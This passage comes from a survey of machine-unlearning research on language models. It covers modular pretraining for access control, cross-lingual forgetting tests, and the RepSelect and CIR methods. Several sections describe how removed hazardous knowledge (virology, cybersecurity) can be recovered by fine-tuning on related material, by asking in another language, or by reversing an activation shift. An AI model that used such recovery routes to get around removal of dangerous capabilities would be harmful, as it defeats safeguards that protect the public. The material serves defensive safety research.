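*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended routing to several subjects at once. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module to each feed-forward layer for every restricted subject. Text on a subject always updates that subject's module but only sometimes updates the shared weights. Developers can then switch modules on or off for different users.

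They trained models with 800 million weights on general text and small amounts of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. GRAM came close to matching five separately trained models, each with a different selection of subjects, while using only as much computing as training one. This held for models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. A conventional unlearning method also suppressed the subjects, but fine-tuning on about half a million tokens reversed most of its effect.

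A simpler method did equally well in the main comparison. Roland and colleagues trained a base model without the restricted subjects, froze it, and trained a LoRA correction for each subject. Removing a correction restores the base model exactly, so a low-rank matrix can contain what a model learns about virology from a modest amount of text. But the removal is complete because the base model was never trained on that text. UNLEARN lacks this advantage because its model already has the knowledge.

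The corrections also interfered with one another. Performance on virology fell when the corrections for other subjects were active too, whereas GRAM's modules worked about as well together as alone. GRAM also did better when only half of the training data had labels. Its models kept 60% of the ordinary model's training progress on the subjects they were supposed to lack, compared with 85% for filtering and LoRA, which both had to treat the unlabelled text as safe.

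All of these methods have to start before or during pretraining, so they can't repair an existing model. Roland and colleagues don't know how later instruction tuning would affect the separation. They warn that if an unwanted ability overlaps heavily with a wanted one, no method may be able to separate them cleanly.

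## Which directions must be removed for the forgetting to last?

A model that passes a forgetting test may still give the unwanted answer when someone asks in another language, or after further training on related material. Either result suggests that the edit blocked one way of retrieving the knowledge without removing it. Tests like these therefore give better evidence than a single benchmark about which directions a method needs to remove.

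### The same question in another language

Lizzo and Heck created cTOFU by translating TOFU's questions about invented authors into Spanish, Italian, Hindi and Chinese. They also romanized the Hindi and Chinese questions, writing the same words in the Latin alphabet. Bilingual reviewers found that 93% to 99% of the translations they sampled preserved the facts. Lizzo and Heck then made several models forget 20 of the invented authors in one language and tested the models in the others. The table shows results for Llama 3 after UNLEARN removed those authors using only English questions.

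| Language of the test | Forget quality | Utility before | Utility after |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.257 | 0.623 | 0.605 |
| Italian | 0.249 | 0.610 | 0.517 |
| Spanish | 0.197 | 0.592 | 0.511 |
| Hindi, romanized | 0.174 | 0.529 | 0.410 |
| Hindi, native script | 0.040 | 0.410 | 0.284 |

Native-script Hindi is the only failure, missing both the 0.1 and 0.05 thresholds. Aya 23 also failed in native-script Hindi and Chinese but passed in the romanized versions. The other six methods did far worse across languages. After Llama 3 forgot the authors in English, the best of the six scored about 2 × 10⁻¹² in Spanish.

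Transfer is weaker in the other direction. When UNLEARN used native-script Hindi questions, Llama 3 passed in Hindi but failed in English, with a score of 0.002. With romanized Hindi questions, it narrowly passed in English, with a score of 0.112. The words are the same, so the script must matter, probably because the model splits the two scripts into different tokens.

The table also shows collateral damage that an English test would miss. Utility fell by 3% in English, 14% in Spanish, 15% in Italian and 31% in native-script Hindi. Lizzo and Heck treat the Hindi failure as evidence that the facts remain accessible, but forget quality also falls when an edit damages a model's answers. The Hindi score rose from about 8 × 10⁻¹⁷ before unlearning to 0.04, which is a large change but still not a pass. Someone would have to read the Hindi answers to tell whether the model still knows the authors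 or has just become worse at Hindi.

The papers agree that native-script Hindi fails, and QR-Erase scored 0.0498 on it. The main table of the QR-Erase paper seems to contradict this because Lizzo and Heck list Hindi there as a pass, with a score of 0.174 for UNLEARN and 0.182 for QR-Erase with high-energy layers. The paper's appendix confirms that these scores are for romanized Hindi, but the main table omits the word "romanized".

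The UNLEARN and QR-Erase results agree too closely in other places. For Llama 3, forgetting in Hindi and testing in Italian gave a p-value of 9.23 × 10⁻⁷ with both methods. For Mixtral, forgetting in Italian and testing in Chinese gave 1.27 × 10⁻²² with UNLEARN and 1.29 × 10⁻²² with QR-Erase. The test compares 400 answers from each of two models, so it can produce only certain p-values, and near 10⁻²² neighbouring values differ by a factor of about two. A 2% difference is therefore possible between averages over several runs, but not between single runs. This makes the QR-Erase figures weak independent confirmation of the cross-language results.

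### What do the languages share?

To explain the transfer, Lizzo and Heck extracted a task subspace for each language. They compared the weight changes from training on the facts with the changes from unrelated control tasks, and kept the directions specific to the facts. They then split these directions into a part that all languages share and a remainder for each language. Removing the shared part made the model pass the forgetting test in every language, with little loss of utility. Removing one language's remainder mostly affected that language.

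Lizzo and Heck conclude that the facts are stored mainly in the shared part. That is plausible, but removing one language's remainder also stopped the model from answering in that language, even though the shared part was still there. The remainder may help the model understand the question or word the answer. If so, removing it hides the facts in one language and leaves them available in the others. The experiment also lacks a control that removes a random part of the same size.

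Lizzo and Heck found that unlearning in every language except one improved forgetting in the omitted language, compared with unlearning in a single language. This held whichever language they omitted.

In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) also found evidence of shared knowledge, using a clearer measure. They taught Qwen2.5-7B about the fictional authors in TOFU in one language, made it forget two of them in another, and tested it in five languages. A separate language model judged whether each answer agreed with the correct one in meaning, so a low score meant that answers were wrong, not just that they differed from a retrained model's.

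A model that learned about the authors in Turkish scored 99 out of 100 in Turkish but 11 in English. Unlearning in English still lowered its Turkish score by 55 points, while unlearning in Chinese lowered it by 17. The model could evidently access the facts from English questions, although it could rarely state them in English. Similarly, a model that had learned the facts in English scored 61 points higher on German questions when the researchers told it to answer in English.

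Xiang and colleagues then found that unlearning mostly changed the late layers, where the model prepares its answer. In the early and middle layers, translations of the same question produce similar activations, and unlearning barely changed those activations.

They also checked whether the facts were still in the model. They measured the average change that unlearning causes in activations, using authors other than the forgotten ones, and reversed it while the model answered. This restored about half of the lost performance in Qwen and 90% in Gemma 2 9B, without any training. A direction calculated from English questions also restored answers in the other languages. These figures are upper limits, because they chose the strength of the reversal that recovered the most forgotten facts.

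Their main unlearning method trained the model to prefer answers like "I don't know", but gradient ascent and NPO gave similar results. All three seem to have installed something like an off switch that works across languages. They didn't test UNLEARN, so the shared part that Lizzo and Heck removed could be the facts themselves or something the model needs to express them.

### Relearning as a test

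Further training is a stricter test. If a model trains again on the facts it forgot, it may answer well afterwards only because it relearned them. In 2024, Deeb and Roger proposed a more informative test, which trains the model on related facts and measures its recall of forgotten facts that are absent from the new training data. If the model recalls those facts, the information must still have been in the weights. The experiments with LACUNA and with athletes' sports used the same logic.

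Low recovery is harder to interpret, since the training may have been too short. A commenter raised this objection to *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]*, an online report of early work on methods that limit damage in advance instead of repairing it. The reply promised longer tests, in which recovery levels off. In the same report, gradient projection, which keeps the forget gradient orthogonal to the retain gradient, helped forgetting survive further training. A stricter rule, which changes a weight only if the two gradients have the same sign, worked better.

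Sondej and Yang (2025) introduced a method called CIR in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*. They first compared 50 unlearning runs on WMDP's cybersecurity questions to find out when forgetting survives relearning. Forgetting lasted if it occurred before the loss on retained text had risen by 0.1%. Relearning usually reversed any forgetting that came later.

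They think the later forgetting is fragile because it comes from damage to general features. One way to make a model less likely to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris" is to weaken its representation of the word "capital". In a small Llama model, the weight update for forgetting this fact had a cosine similarity of 0.84 with the update for forgetting that Madrid is the capital of Spain. Training on other facts about capitals would repair such damage, and the model would again answer "Paris".

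CIR therefore removes common directions before it calculates each update. It projects the average activation and the 24 main directions of variation out of a layer's inputs, and does the same with 36 directions for the gradients at the layer's output. What remains should be specific to the unwanted fact. Accuracy after relearning was lowest when the edits were made to layers 6 to 12 of a 32-layer model. That fits Xiang and colleagues' finding that reversible unlearning acts in late layers, although editing layers 24 to 30 gave the second-lowest accuracy.

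### How RepSelect weakens the strongest directions

Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, replaced CIR's hard projection with a gradual one. RepSelect adds up the forget gradient over the whole forget set for each weight matrix in the feed-forward layers. It then finds the gradient's 512 strongest directions vᵢ, with singular values λᵢ, and changes each layer input a to

a′ = a − Σᵢ (1 − λ_min/λᵢ)(a · vᵢ)vᵢ

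where λ_min is the smallest of the 512 singular values. The formula multiplies the part of a along vᵢ by λ_min/λᵢ. If there were only three directions, with singular values 10, 4 and 1, it would multiply them by 0.1, 0.25 and 1. Directions outside the top 512 keep their full strength.

RepSelect applies the same damping on the output side, so it divides each piece of the gradient by its factor twice. The three pieces start with sizes 10, 4 and 1 and end with sizes 0.1, 0.25 and 1. This reverses their order, so the strongest direction in the forget gradient gets the smallest update.

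Some unwanted behaviour rarely appears unless something brings it out. RepSelect therefore trains a temporary LoRA correction on the forget set, calculates the gradient with it in place, and discards the correction. It then changes the weights in a single step.

Sondej and colleagues compared RepSelect with gradient difference, NPO, SimNPO, RMU and UNDIAL, which retrains a model on adjusted versions of its own predictions. Every method got 30 tuning trials and had to stop unlearning before the KL divergence from the original model's predictions, averaged over 128 Wikipedia passages, exceeded 0.01. This limit prevents a method from appearing to forget more just because it does more general damage.

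The tests used five datasets on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Three datasets covered knowledge of hazardous biology, hazardous cybersecurity and facts about famous people. The other two covered tendencies to give advice on animal abuse and to flatter users. The researchers avoided TOFU because testing on facts recently added by fine-tuning may overstate how well forgetting lasts.

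RepSelect did best in all 15 combinations of model and dataset. After relearning, its reduction in the probability of the unwanted answers was 4 to 40 times that of the best competing method, with a median of 10. These ratios are large partly because the competitors' reductions were so small. On biology with Llama, after the same further training, the average probability per token of the correct answer was 16.8% for the original model, 14.8% for NPO and 3.8% for RepSelect, a lasting drop of 2 percentage points for NPO and 13 for RepSelect.

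The result doesn't depend on the exact budget. With a budget of 0.003, RepSelect's figure rose to 7.7%, while no competitor got below 11% even with a budget of 0.3. At that loosest setting, RepSelect reached 0.5%, but the model's MMLU accuracy fell from 71% to 49%. More damage came with more lasting forgetting here, so Sondej and Yang's 0.1% threshold doesn't hold in general.

At the standard budget, RepSelect lowered MMLU accuracy by at most half a point. Tests on Wikipedia passages and MMLU can miss damage close to the target, but damage also appeared small when Llama continued passages from ordinary biology web pages. The overlap with the real text fell only from 31.3% to 30.8%.

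### Tendencies come back more easily

The results for tendencies are weaker. On animal abuse, RepSelect lowered the probability of harmful answers after relearning by only about 13% per token. Sondej and colleagues point out that the reduction compounds. Since 0.87⁵⁰ is about 0.001, a particular 50-token answer becomes about a thousand times less likely. But the calculation covers only one wording, and a model can give the same harmful advice in many.

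RepSelect slowed the return of the harmful behaviour, but relearning still left the model more likely to produce it than the original Llama model had been. Before any relearning, the original gave the harmful answers an average probability of 15.6% per token. The model edited with RepSelect started at 12.8% and rose to 17.8% after relearning.

Sondej and Yang had expected this difficulty. Their approach assumes that common features are irrelevant to the target. This assumption suits obscure facts better than habits such as deception, whose features may be common in ordinary text. The commenter on the progress report asked what information unlearning is supposed to remove in such cases. A model needs to understand cruelty to recognise it, so the knowledge required for cruel behaviour may have to stay.

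### Are the weak directions really specific to the target?

To explain why RepSelect works, Sondej and colleagues argue that the strongest directions in the forget set represent content it shares with ordinary text. Changing these directions is harmful, and relearning restores them. The weak directions supposedly contain what is specific to the forget set.

Their measurements only partly support this. The table shows how much of the variation in one Llama layer's activations lies along different groups of directions, ranked by their strength on hazardous biology text.

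| Rank of directions | Share of variation, forget text | Share of variation, retained text | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 19.3% | 4.5% | 4.3 |
| 11–30 | 9.4% | 3.6% | 2.6 |
| 31–100 | 14.0% | 6.3% | 2.2 |
| 101–300 | 17.2% | 9.8% | 1.8 |
| 300–400 | 5.0% | 3.6% | 1.4 |

The ten strongest directions carry more of the variation in retained text than the hundred or so weakest ones do, so changing them harms the model's performance on that text. But they also have the highest ratio, so by this measure they distinguish hazardous biology from ordinary biology better than the weak ones do.

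Weak directions probably help because retained abilities depend on them less. The same argument underlies Huang and colleagues' result that the best step divides the forget gradient by the curvature of the retain loss. Sondej and colleagues reason similarly for a newer version of RepSelect, which they now recommend. It takes its directions from the retain gradient and divides by the squares of the singular values. A direction that is strong in the forget set then keeps its full strength unless it also matters for retained text. On facts about famous people, Qwen3.5-9B's answer probability after relearning was 23.8% with directions from the retain set, compared with 37.5% with directions from the forget set.

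More direct evidence that the choice of directions affects how long forgetting lasts comes from Sondej and colleagues, who confined the unlearning update to one band of directions at a time. Weaker bands generally produced more forgetting within the budget and lost less of it to relearning. They also compared where different kinds of training change the weights. Of the change within the 400 strongest directions in the forget text, 34% fell in the top 50 during relearning, compared with 12.5% expected from a random change. The share was 33% to 41% for the competing unlearning methods and about 6% for RepSelect.

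About two thirds of the change from relearning still lay outside the top 50 directions, so relearning can still affect RepSelect's edits. However, relearning was less effective when confined to the weaker directions. It raised the answer probability for hazardous biology from 2.0% to 2.7%, while ordinary relearning raised it to 3.8%.

### Three meanings of "shared"

These findings seem hard to reconcile with subspace subtraction. UNLEARN subtracts a few dominant directions of a task matrix, but RepSelect protects the dominant directions of the forget gradient. RepSelect also barely changes shared directions, whereas Lizzo and Heck had to remove a shared part to make a model forget in every language.

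Much of the conflict arises because "shared" has different meanings. In UNLEARN's discrimination step, it means shared with a related task, such as arithmetic; in RepSelect, with retained text; and in the cTOFU experiments, between languages for the same facts. A direction can be shared in one of these senses but not another, as this idealised example shows.

| What the direction represents | Does retained text use it? | Do other languages use it? |
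|---|---|---|
| English sentence structure | Yes | Rarely |
| Biographies in general | Yes | Yes |
| One invented author's birthplace | No | Yes |
| The wording of that birthplace in Hindi | Partly | No |

To make forgetting last in every language, a method would have to remove the birthplace direction and spare the directions for sentence structure and biographies. RepSelect and the removal of a shared multilingual part could both do this, so they don't contradict each other in principle. However, Lizzo and Heck used unrelated tasks as controls, which wouldn't show that directions for biographies in general should be spared. Their shared part may therefore include directions that relearning would restore.

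Sondej and Yang's example about Paris suggests that the strongest part of an update isn't shared across languages. The update for the English sentence was more similar to the one for an English sentence about Madrid (0.84) than to those for translations of the same fact into German (0.54), Spanish (0.48), Russian (0.16) and Portuguese (0.04). This is a single fact in a model with 1 billion weights, and the low figure for Portuguese shows how much small differences in wording can matter. Still, the example fits the idea that dominant directions mostly represent the form of a sentence, while weaker ones represent the fact itself.

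It is also unclear how much UNLEARN's task matrices overlap with the directions that RepSelect protects. RepSelect's temporary LoRA correction is trained on the forget set, much like a task matrix. In Llama 3.2 3B, only 13% to 16% of the correction's weight change fell in the top 50 of the 400 directions, barely more than a random change would put there. If UNLEARN's matrices are similar, subtracting them may change fewer of the strongest activation directions than the method's description suggests.

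Lizzo and Heck list relearning among the tests that future benchmarks should include, but they measured UNLEARN's performance only straight after the edit. Sondej and colleagues tested whether forgetting survives further training, but not whether it carries over to other languages. They warn that developers may have to unlearn a fact separately in each language, because they found low similarity between translations.
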